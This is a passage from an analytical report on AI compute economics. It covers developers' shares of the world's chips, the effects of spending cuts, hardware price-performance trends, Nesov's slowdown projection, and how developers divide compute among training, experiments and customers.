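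Nobody publishes how many chips are in the whole pipeline. If, for illustration, it holds one more year of purchases at the old level of spending, a halt would leave the stock at 178 rather than 100, and the first year after the decision would be the same as under flat spending.

### Computing power that the leading developers don't use

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five AI developers with the most computing power together probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The table gives its estimates in H100-equivalents, out of about 16 million in operation.

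| Developer | Estimate, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Disclosed data center power of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Known chips at an Amazon campus, and an OpenAI memo estimating 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta's AI lab | Roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates of the split with Meta's other uses |
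| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Known size of its Colossus data centers |

Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. The OpenAI estimate is the firmest because reported cloud spending of $16 billion implies a similar number. It would be up to 30% lower, however, if OpenAI's power figure included cooling and other overheads. The estimates for Google and Meta are little more than informed guesses about how the two companies divide their chips, and Meta's 2.3 million includes chips that may not yet have been running. The estimates also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Including those chips might raise the developers' combined share by as much as five percentage points.

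Other companies use the rest to run open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), build their own smaller language models, and generate images and video. They also use much of it to choose which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly the leading developers could run out of room to increase their share of the world's computing power. In the example, the top two start with 20%. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

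If spending is cut, the two developers run out of room to expand their share of the installed chips much sooner, because the total number of chips grows more slowly. The next table extends Epoch AI's illustration to the three spending scenarios, showing how many years would pass before the two developers needed every chip in the world, ignoring retirements.

| Scenario | They grow 4-fold a year | They grow 2.5-fold a year |
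|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 3.4 | Never |
| Flat spending | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Halved spending | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Halted spending | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In theory, the two leaders could keep up reference growth through three years of flat spending. Their share of the world's computing power would rise from 20% to 76% by the end of the third year, which would require nearly everyone else to give up chips. Google and Meta probably wouldn't do so willingly, since they have frontier developers of their own. The five developers together have much less room to grow. They already use somewhat less than half of the world's computing power, so they would be using all of it after little more than a doubling. At reference growth, that takes about ten months if the total stock has stopped growing.

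OpenAI and Anthropic probably have less room to grow by taking a larger share of the installed chips than when Epoch AI made its estimates. Epoch estimated that the two companies had 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025. If their share has kept growing by a third a year, it will reach 20–27% by the end of 2026.

### Who would take over idle chips, and at what price?

A company can quickly start using chips that another company installed. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That was more than Anthropic had spent on computing power in 2025. Demand was strong at the time, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

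After a crash caused by weak demand, chip rents could fall far. OpenAI's reported computing bill of $16 billion for 2025 works out to roughly $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Its data centers drew about 1.1 kilowatts for each one, which costs 11 cents an hour if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and cooling add to that, but because the owner has already paid for the chip, any rent above these running costs is better than switching it off. A developer that still had money could then get far more computing power for the same budget.

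Even if chips became cheap to rent, many developers might not have the money. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing power out of revenue and outside funding, and a crash could reduce both. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses and already own their chips. Low rents would therefore tend to shift computing power towards developers that still had cash, and might not raise the total used for frontier AI.

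Long contracts would also slow the transfer. Epoch AI points out that customers have reserved much of the world's capacity for years to come, although a customer with chips it no longer needs has good reason to pass them on. For example, Meta may owe up to $14.7 billion over five years under one of its cloud agreements, but it owes less if the provider sells the capacity to someone else.

If a law capped data center construction, customers would want as much computing power as before but could not get more of it, so few chips would be idle and rents would rise. Developers could still increase their share of the installed chips, but only by outbidding everyone else, which would be expensive, whereas in a slump they could do it cheaply.

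Some chips are also more useful than others for large training runs. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during a run, which is easiest when they sit in one place with very fast connections. A single large site such as Colossus 1 can therefore be used for training directly. Developers can also spread a run over several data centers if the links between them are good enough, but chips scattered among dozens of small operators are poorly suited to it. Those chips are better for serving customers and for small experiments, which divide into separate jobs. A developer could rent them for that work and free its own largest sites for training.

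### Why progress would probably slow without stopping

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly when the leading developers can no longer increase their share of installed chips. It argues that flat spending can keep adding to the stock of chips for years, that chips will keep improving, and that companies can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

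If spending stays flat, growth in the stock of chips slows gradually, so the stock-and-flow arithmetic supports the first part of this view. The argument is weaker for deeper cuts, and if chip purchases stop, better chips no longer help. Only the last of Epoch AI's reasons then still applies. A developer with a fixed number of chips can do the same number of calculations each year, so it can do larger training runs only by running them longer or taking chips from other work. Any further progress has to come from better software.

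Epoch AI describes a slowdown that comes after the leading developers have taken most of the world's chips, when they could no longer soften a spending cut by taking over anyone else's. A cut in 2027 would still leave them some chips to take over, but the same cut in 2030 might leave them almost none.

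## Would chips keep getting cheaper if AI spending fell?

If spending stays flat, computing power eventually grows only as fast as chips improve per dollar. In the reference case, chips improve 30% a year, and an immediate drop to that growth rate would delay the 1,000-fold milestone by 20 months if software were unaffected. If chips improved only 10% a year, the delay would be 28 months.

A cut in AI spending could speed up or slow down the fall in chip prices. Chipmakers with unsold stock lower their prices. But they also fund the next generation of chips from AI revenue, so a long slump could slow its development.

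### Where the gains come from

Price-performance has improved by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. Epoch AI finds that it rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters in the data gives about 40% a year. The 49% average looks more reliable over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, cost 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and did about 200 times as much work. That is a 37-fold gain in work per dollar, which is also about 49% a year.

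Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, calculates in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) that a single Nvidia chip became about 5,000 times faster at running AI models in 12 years. He breaks this gain into factors that multiply together, so the last column gives each factor's share of the total gain in logarithms.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 32 | 41% |
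| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2 | 8% |

AI chips can use shorter numbers, which need much smaller circuits, because AI models still work with rough arithmetic. Nvidia went from 32 bits per number to as few as 4. Chips also save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. For a single multiplication and addition, fetching the instruction and the data used about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. With an instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers, fetching uses about a fifth as much energy as the arithmetic.

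Shortening the numbers that chips work on was the biggest source of past gains, but it has little room left, since only two more halvings separate 4 bits from 1. Dally expects better number formats, sparsity and data movement to make chips another ten times as energy-efficient. At the pace of the previous 12 years, that would take about four years. Epoch AI's trend depends less on shorter numbers, because it multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same.

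Smaller transistors directly save very little money. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes less than 15% of that cost to the circuits that do the calculations. Memory costs $2,900, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, costs $1,100. Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is around 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000. Epoch AI notes that the margin is probably lower on most sales, because Nvidia usually sells its chips as part of larger systems with lower margins.

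Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Networking is another large cost that does not follow the chip trend. In one cost estimate for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, networking made up about a fifth of the total, which was roughly $49,000 per chip. Putting more computing power into each unit reduces this cost because the cluster needs fewer connections.

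### Nesov's projection to 2050

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is the best-known attempt to work out what happens when spending stops growing. It compares the computers that trained, or could train, the leading models of different years. The table gives their computing power in H100-equivalents.

| Year | Training system | H100-equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
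| 2022 | About 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7,200 | Not given |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 million | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 15 million | $140 billion |

In this series, computing power per system grows 3.55-fold a year, while cost grows 2.35-fold a year from 2024. Nesov thought a $140 billion system was borderline plausible. The next system, at $770 billion in 2030, probably could not be built unless AI had become far more useful by then.

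If the budget stops growing, systems can grow only through better price-performance, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028, the systems grow about 2,000-fold. Another 2,000-fold at 1.4-fold a year takes 22 to 23 years, which is how Nesov arrived at 2050. The same growth therefore takes about 3.7 times as long as before.

The date depends heavily on the growth rate. The second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years at 49% a year, compared with 29 years at the reference case's 30%.

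Nesov's estimates of data center size for 2026 have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists the largest known data center, Colossus 2, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate of hardware costs also fits. Nesov assumed that Blackwell systems offered about twice as much computing power per dollar as H100 systems. Based on Epoch AI's prices for the chips alone, the GB200 offers 1.9 times as much per dollar as an H100 bought in late 2024, and the newer GB300 offers 2.6 times as much.

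Nesov's cost estimate for the whole site looks too low. A system of this size draws about a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the typical up-front cost of a gigawatt site at $38 billion, and Nesov later used about $50 billion. The comparison is rough because newer sites hold more computing power per gigawatt, but it suggests higher spending has driven more of the growth than Nesov assumed.

Growth also seems to be falling behind the projection for 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January of that year, about a quarter of the 15 million Nesov projected for 2028. But developers can train across several sites, and someone may build a larger one by the end of 2028. Nesov himself thought sites of the necessary size would more likely appear between 2029 and 2031.

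But companies have turned out to have much more money than Nesov expected. The post's discussion assumed that a large cloud company could afford about $80 billion a year, while Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion in 2026. Spending may therefore reach its limit later than 2028, though the arithmetic of what follows is the same.

### How much slower would growth be?

Several readers thought Nesov's slowdown was too severe. One pointed out that Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear, which would make data centers with Nvidia chips 30–60% cheaper. Another broke down growth by the supply of chips instead of by money:

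growth in training compute = growth in computing power per unit of chip area × growth in chip area produced × growth in the share used for one training run

This commenter estimated growth of 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.4-fold a year, up to 2028. After that, the share could not keep rising, but chips would still improve 1.2-fold a year and factory output would still grow 1.3-fold. Together these give 1.56-fold growth a year, so progress would be 2.8 times slower instead of 3.7.

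Nesov replied that margins matter less than they seem to, because they can only be removed once. Even if 60% of a system's cost were avoidable margin, removing it would shorten the 22.5 years by only about 2.8. If margins fell before 2030, the extra growth would come before the slowdown, making the contrast with later growth sharper.

In a later comment, Nesov put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of a data center's cost. The comment counts $22 billion of Nvidia hardware in a $50 billion site, so at Nvidia's overall margin of 75%, the margin would be about a third of the cost. Eliminating that third would give a buyer half again as much computing power for the same money, which equals about one year's growth at 49% a year.

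Nesov and the second commenter eventually agreed that growth of about 1.55-fold a year was plausible, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. But Nesov assumed that investment would grow 10% a year, since even the largest budgets of the dot-com bubble look small 25 years later. That is a reasonable forecast for the decades after a crash, but it doesn't show what would happen if spending stayed flat. In that case, factories could sell 30% more chip area each year only if the price per unit of area fell by 23% a year. Nesov doubted that this price would fall at all, because chips are becoming more complicated to make.

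### Does better hardware depend on AI revenue?

Another reader questioned the assumption that the price-performance trend would continue. The reader argued that keeping up the pace of hardware progress probably takes ever more research, so if spending on chips leveled off, Nvidia's research budget would too, and progress could nearly stop.

AI pays for most of Nvidia's research. In the quarter to late July, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development, 64% more than a year earlier, and data centers brought in 93% of its revenue (Nvidia, 2026). This money is important because, as Dally explains in Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, each chip now needs newly invented techniques, whereas a generation ago engineers could rely on transistors getting smaller and faster.

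Smaller transistors depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. TSMC's capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 and that analysts forecast $75–90 billion for 2027. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 plants at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to Zhang's article on the quarter's results.

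AI's share of TSMC's sales is uncertain. High-performance computing made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that category also includes ordinary processors. AI accelerators alone made up a high-teens percentage of 2025 revenue, according to the earnings call text on SemiWiki. AI's share in 2026 is probably well above the high teens but below 68%.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, is even more exposed to a fall in AI spending because it has few other large uses. Chip designers' spending on it rose by roughly $20 billion in 2025, two-thirds of the increase in their spending on all components. If AI purchases fell, memory makers would have little reason to develop the next version quickly.

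The strongest reason to doubt that research would collapse is that it costs these companies little compared with what they earn. In the same quarter, Nvidia spent $19.7 billion buying back its own shares, nearly three times its research budget. If its revenue halved and its gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, it would still have about $24 billion of gross profit a quarter, almost three times its total operating expenses. It also developed much of its newest platform, Vera Rubin, on the smaller budgets of earlier years, so returning to the 2025 budget would not end new designs.

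But if AI spending stopped completely, Nvidia would lose its data center sales, and its other business would not cover its current research budget. It would also owe its suppliers a great deal, since its supply commitments had reached $390 billion by late October, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

TSMC could also absorb some loss of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, its gross margin was 67.7%, while operating expenses, which include research, took only 7.8% of revenue. The margin would shrink quickly if new factories stood half empty, because the buildings and machines cost almost as much when idle. But smartphones still bring in 21% of TSMC's revenue, and phone makers also want better transistors.

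Some of the next improvements are also well under way. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin systems by November 2026, and Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) describe them as a "step jump" in performance relative to total cost of ownership. TSMC plans to start trial production of its A14 process in 2027 and volume production in 2028, and says more customers are helping to develop it than helped with its current leading process at the same stage. TSMC does not expect to use the next generation of lithography machines until 2030. A spending cut in 2027 would come too late to affect the design of Rubin and probably too late to stop A14, though it could slow the move to volume production.

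Past slumps give some support to this view. World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, yet Intel moved from 130-nanometer chips that year to 90-nanometer ones in early 2004 and 65-nanometer ones about two years later. Sales fell about 9% in 2009, but Intel introduced 32-nanometer chips in January 2010, a little over two years after its 45-nanometer ones. Clock speeds did stop rising much in the mid-2000s, but that was because processors ran too hot.

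But both slumps were short. Sales had passed their old peaks by 2004 and 2010, so chipmakers had good reason to keep investing. They also sold to many industries. These slumps therefore provide little evidence about the effects of a five-year slump among the customers who buy most of the advanced chips.

### Learning curves

A learning curve offers a different reason why progress might slow. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its cumulative output doubles, because manufacturers find savings as they gain experience:

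cost per unit = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^−b

A larger *b* means faster learning. If output grows at a steady rate, cumulative output does too, and costs fall by the same percentage every year. The learning curve then predicts the same costs as a trend that depends only on time. If output stalls, the learning curve predicts a slower fall in costs than the time trend does.

In the reference case, cumulative output grows about 2.5-fold a year and price-performance improves 1.3-fold. If learning explains all of this improvement, *b* is 0.29, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of computing power by 18%. The table shows how the yearly improvement would change if spending stopped growing.

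| Scenario | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Flat spending | 30% | 18% | 13% |
| Halved spending | 30% | 10% | 8% |

The effect on computing power takes longer to build up. After three years of flat spending, the installed stock would be only 9% smaller than if chips had kept improving 30% a year. After ten years it would be 61% smaller, and price-performance would by then be improving 4% a year.

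These figures probably exaggerate the slowdown, because they count only AI chips. Manufacturers also learn from making processors for phones and ordinary computers, so their relevant experience would keep growing at a steadier pace. How much of the improvement comes from experience is also unclear. People buy more chips when they are cheaper, which would produce the same pattern even if manufacturers learned nothing. The slumps of 2001 and 2009 don't help separate these two effects, because cumulative output kept rising through both.

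Nesov also told the reader who expected improvement to stop that advances in chipmaking take many years, so the experience and money from the AI boom may not have had their full effect yet. If so, hardware could keep improving well into the 2030s even if spending leveled off before then.

### Cheaper at first, slower later

In the short run, a drop in demand would probably make computing power cheaper. The reverse happened in 2026, when demand for rented chips exceeded supply and prices rose.

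Before late 2025, cloud companies had spare chips and competed on price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which uses a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, though many people had expected it to keep falling as cheaper Blackwell systems arrived. A customer with a fixed budget could then rent 28% fewer of the same chips than five months earlier.

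Posted prices also rose. The *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) finds that the median on-demand price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that rise may come from a change in which chips providers listed. The price of the group that includes the H100 rose less, from $1.35 to $1.60.

The shortage raised the price of new hardware too. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory would reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects. According to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion in capital spending that Microsoft planned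 for its 2026 fiscal year.

A spending cut would reverse some of these price increases. If Microsoft and its competitors all halved their budgets, they would probably still get more than half as many chips, because memory makers, server makers and Nvidia would have to compete for orders. Buyers might also wait for prices to fall further, which would worsen the glut, just as cloud companies worsened the shortage by rushing to buy before the next price increase.

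The discount depends mostly on Nvidia. If its gross margin fell from 75% to 50% and its costs stayed the same, the price of its hardware would halve. A $50 billion data center with $22 billion of Nvidia hardware would then cost $11 billion less, so a dollar would buy 28% more computing power, about as much as the reference case gains from a year of better chips.

Slower research would eventually cancel that gain. Suppose chips already in development keep price-performance improving 30% a year for two years after the cut, and the rate then drops to 10%. The slower improvement would offset the 28% discount after another year and a half. Buyers would therefore get more computing power per dollar than on the old trend for the first three and a half years, and less than on that trend every year afterward.

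## How would a smaller fleet of chips be divided among training, experiments and customers?

Final training runs have used only a small part of developers' computing power, so a developer with fewer chips than it planned for can keep enlarging these runs for some time by using fewer chips for experiments or customers. The spending cut then affects new models later, but the developer loses revenue if it serves customers with fewer chips, and its later software progress slows if it runs fewer experiments. The delays calculated so far are based on the assumption that computing power for training falls in proportion to the total.

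### What developers use their chips for

The most detailed breakdown of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the R&D total went to final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. Much of that probably paid for a single model, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, artificial training data, models OpenAI never released and other research.

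These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They also leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

Final training runs also took up a minority of R&D compute spending at two Chinese developers much smaller than OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, compared with 10% for OpenAI, based on spending the two Chinese companies disclosed when they went public. These estimates are rough, and the training compute of MiniMax's video models is especially uncertain. Without those models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

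These are shares of spending, not calculations. Chips usually do fewer calculations per dollar in experiments, because they sit idle while researchers fix a failed job or prepare the next one. If experiments did half as many calculations per dollar as final training runs, then final training runs with a tenth of the spending would do 18% of the calculations.

More recent figures split R&D from inference, but not final training runs from experiments.

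| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | About $7 billion | About 44% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than $3 billion | Less than a third |

The two rows for 2025 are the least reliable. OpenAI's R&D figure is a projection cited by Epoch AI, and its inference figure is what remains of the company's reported $16 billion computing bill after subtracting R&D. Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, which may reflect some costs other than chips. The 2026 row comes from Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

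R&D took more than half of the computing budget in every row, even though customer demand was growing very quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was less than four times as high, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI has a larger budget and has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI.

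### When is the split right?

Inference earns revenue now, a training run improves the next model, and experiments improve all later models. A developer wants to divide its fleet so that the combined value of the three uses is as high as possible. At the best split, one more unit of computing power would add the same value in each of them:

marginal value of inference = marginal value of training = marginal value of experiments

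If the last chip serving customers earns $2 an hour but would be worth $3 an hour in experiments, moving it gains the developer $1 an hour. Moving more chips adds value until the two uses are worth the same for the last chip in each. A developer that can rent chips freely should also keep renting more until this shared value falls to the market rent.

The value of inference is the easiest to measure, but average revenue can be a misleading guide to it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned an average of more than $5 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. One more chip might earn about as much if customers are waiting for capacity, but nothing if chips are already idle. Part of the revenue is also a return on earlier research. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months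 old.

A training run is harder to value because its payoff depends on what competitors release in the meantime. The payoff also comes in large steps, since a developer that stops a run halfway doesn't get half of the improvement.

Experiments are the hardest use of chips to value because many fail, while a successful one can improve several generations of models. Some of the benefit also goes to competitors. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns what worked at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. A developer that considers only its own profits will therefore run fewer experiments than would be best for the industry's progress.

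### Shrinking a fleet from 100 units to 70

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 for customers, 10 for the next training run and 60 for experiments and other research, which is close to OpenAI's split in 2024. Its fleet then shrinks to 70 units. The table shows three ways to make the cut. In each, the uses the developer doesn't protect all shrink by the same percentage.

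| Choice | Customers | Next training run | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Cut everything equally | 21 | 7 | 42 |
| Protect customers | 30 | 5.7 | 34.3 |
| Protect the next training run | 20 | 10 | 40 |

If the developer cuts all three uses by 30%, it loses 30% of its revenue, assuming all the chips serving customers were busy and prices stay the same. The next model gets 30% less training compute, which puts it about two months behind at the reference case's growth in effective compute. The developer could instead train the model as planned on fewer chips, but a 100-day run would then take 143 days. Experiments also fall by 30%, which would slow later software progress. How much depends on how much researchers need experiments.

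Protecting customers' share of the chips keeps revenue intact but cuts the computing power for both kinds of research by 43%. The next model then arrives a little more than three months late, and later software is set back more than under either of the other two choices.

Protecting the next training run takes little from customers and experiments, because the run is so small. Customers lose only one more unit, and experiments two more, than if all three uses were cut by 30%. Revenue falls by a third instead of 30%, and the next model arrives on time with as much training compute as planned. A developer could even protect both customers and the training run by halving its experiments, which nobody outside the company would notice at first.

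Cutting every use by the same percentage is best if a 1% change in a given use is worth the same amount however large that use is. The value of *x* units is then *a* × log(*x*), where *a* is a weight for how much the use matters, and the marginal value is *a* ÷ *x*. The best split makes these marginal values equal, so each use gets a share of the fleet in proportion to its weight. With weights of 30, 10 and 60, the uses get 30%, 10% and 60% of the fleet, whatever its size.

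But whatever shrinks the fleet may also change the weights. If customers lose interest in AI and the weight of inference halves, the best split of 70 units is about 12 for customers, 8 for training and 49 for experiments, so experiments fall by only 18%. If investors instead demand quick profits and the weights of training and experiments both halve, customers and experiments each get about 32 units. That is more than customers had before the cut, but a drop of almost half for experiments. So two slumps that remove the same number of chips could have very different effects on research.

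### How a developer can hide a slowdown

A developer can use the same reallocation to keep its training runs growing when its fleet grows too slowly to support them. The next table shows the developer with 100 units over four years of flat spending. It assumes that the developer's fleet grows at the same rate as the world's installed stock, ignoring retirements, and that its training runs keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as in the reference case.

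| | Fleet | Training runs | Training share | Everything else | Everything else in the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Year 1 | 178 | 25 | 14% | 153 | 225 |
| Year 2 | 279 | 63 | 22% | 217 | 563 |
| Year 3 | 411 | 156 | 38% | 255 | 1,406 |
| Year 4 | 583 | 391 | 67% | 192 | 3,516 |

Training runs would grow without slowing for four years, even though the computing power left for everything else would be less than a fifth of its reference level by the third year and would start shrinking in the fourth. In the fifth year, keeping training runs growing at the same pace would take more chips than the developer has. If the developer instead kept their share of chips at 67%, the runs would grow only 1.4-fold that year.

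With deeper cuts, training runs would need the whole fleet sooner. If spending were halved, they would need 61% of it after three years and more than all of it before the end of the fourth. If the fleet stopped growing, they would need all of it after two and a half years.

Few developers would go that far, because experiments would become worth more than extra training long before then. If software progress depends on experiments, bigger training runs also can't make up for all the lost ones. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main forecast that training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, which rules out such reallocation. A developer that favored training would have more training compute and slower software progress than they predict.

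In its 2025 article predicting a slowdown from longer lead times, Epoch AI argued that training compute could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years if training took a larger share of developers' computing power. OpenAI's computing budget was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would buy about 2.9 times as much computing power each year if chips improved 30% a year. To sustain fivefold growth, final training runs would have had to increase their share of the total by about 75% a year, from 7% in 2024 to 22% two years later, which was ambitious but possible.

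The forecast has not yet been properly tested, because growth in developers' total computing power hasn't slowed. In late 2026, computing budgets were still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Developers therefore had little need to take chips from other work to make training runs larger.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though the company's R&D compute budget was rising from about $5 billion to $9 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that post-training was a better use of its computing power, but scaling this up to a larger model would have taken more time than competition allowed. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Data on closed models are too sparse to show whether training compute at the frontier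 has kept growing fivefold.

GPT-5 also shows that a smaller training run doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of chips. Anyone looking for the effects of a spending cut would need to know both the total R&D budget and the size of the largest run, since either can rise while the other falls.

### Would research be the first thing to go?

Research looks easy to cut because a developer can postpone training runs or cancel experiments without letting customers down, and neither activity brings in immediate revenue. Some computing power is also easy to give up. Short-term commitments made up $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026, and they cost markedly more than the same computing power under multiyear contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A developer would have good reason to let such short-term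 commitments lapse in a slump.

MacCarthy and Klaus argue that a slowdown would also weaken the competitive reason for research. They see OpenAI and Anthropic as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each spends heavily on training for ever smaller gains because the other does. If local opposition slows data center construction, training becomes more expensive and a competitor is less likely to pull ahead. Both companies can then spend less on training and use their chips to serve customers, for whom existing models are mostly good enough. As evidence, they note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

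That figure is a reason to doubt the value of very large models, but not of research in general. Azhar's figure suggests that customers move quickly to new models, even if many choose the cheaper ones. Anthropic would not necessarily lose 80% of its revenue by skipping six months of releases, since customers with nothing newer to switch to might stay with the old models. But many could leave if a competitor kept releasing better ones. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

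The prisoner's dilemma argument also applies only when construction slows but demand stays high. If demand crashed, cheap chips would give a developer with cash more reason to try to pull ahead.

Anthropic seems to regard research as necessary. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails at this. A company selling shares has reasons to describe its research as essential, so its behavior is better evidence than its statements.

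Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, despite record spending. Anthropic could have served more customers by taking chips from research, but it kept most of its computing budget for R&D in the first half of the year and rented xAI's data center, probably at a large premium. It behaved similarly in the third quarter. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that revenue growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss, but its computing bill rose from 48% of revenue to 58%.

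This is fairly good evidence that competition protects research when chips are scarce. It is weaker evidence about what happens when money is scarce, because Anthropic had plenty, with $131 billion on hand at the time of the filing by Mowshowitz's count.

Long contracts could protect research even in a slump. According to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion under its commitments, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages more than $100 billion a year, while its third-quarter computing bill was about $40 billion at an annual rate. If customers left, Anthropic could have more chips than it needed to serve the rest. It would have to pay for those chips anyway, so canceling experiments would save almost nothing on them unless it could rent them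 to someone else. Its R&D compute could then rise while its revenue fell, as long as it could pay its bills.

A developer that depends on investors would have fewer options if they stopped funding it. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Even if it had cut its entire $9 billion R&D compute budget without losing revenue, it would still have had an operating loss of about $12 billion. A company in that position would probably have to cut research deeply and keep serving the customers whose payments covered the cost of serving them, whatever its competitors did.

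## Would software progress slow down along with computing power?

A developer short of chips can keep its training runs growing by cutting experiments. How much this slows its later progress depends on how much software progress relies on computing power. If growth in computing power falls from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, the 1,000-fold milestone arrives 20 months late if software progress is unaffected, but eight and a half years late if it immediately slows in proportion.

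Less computing power could slow software progress in two ways. Researchers might run fewer or smaller experiments and so find fewer improvements. A developer whose training runs stop growing might also gain less from improvements it already knows about, because some methods work much better in large runs than in small ones.

### How research turns into better software

Economists use an ideas production function to relate research to progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

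dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

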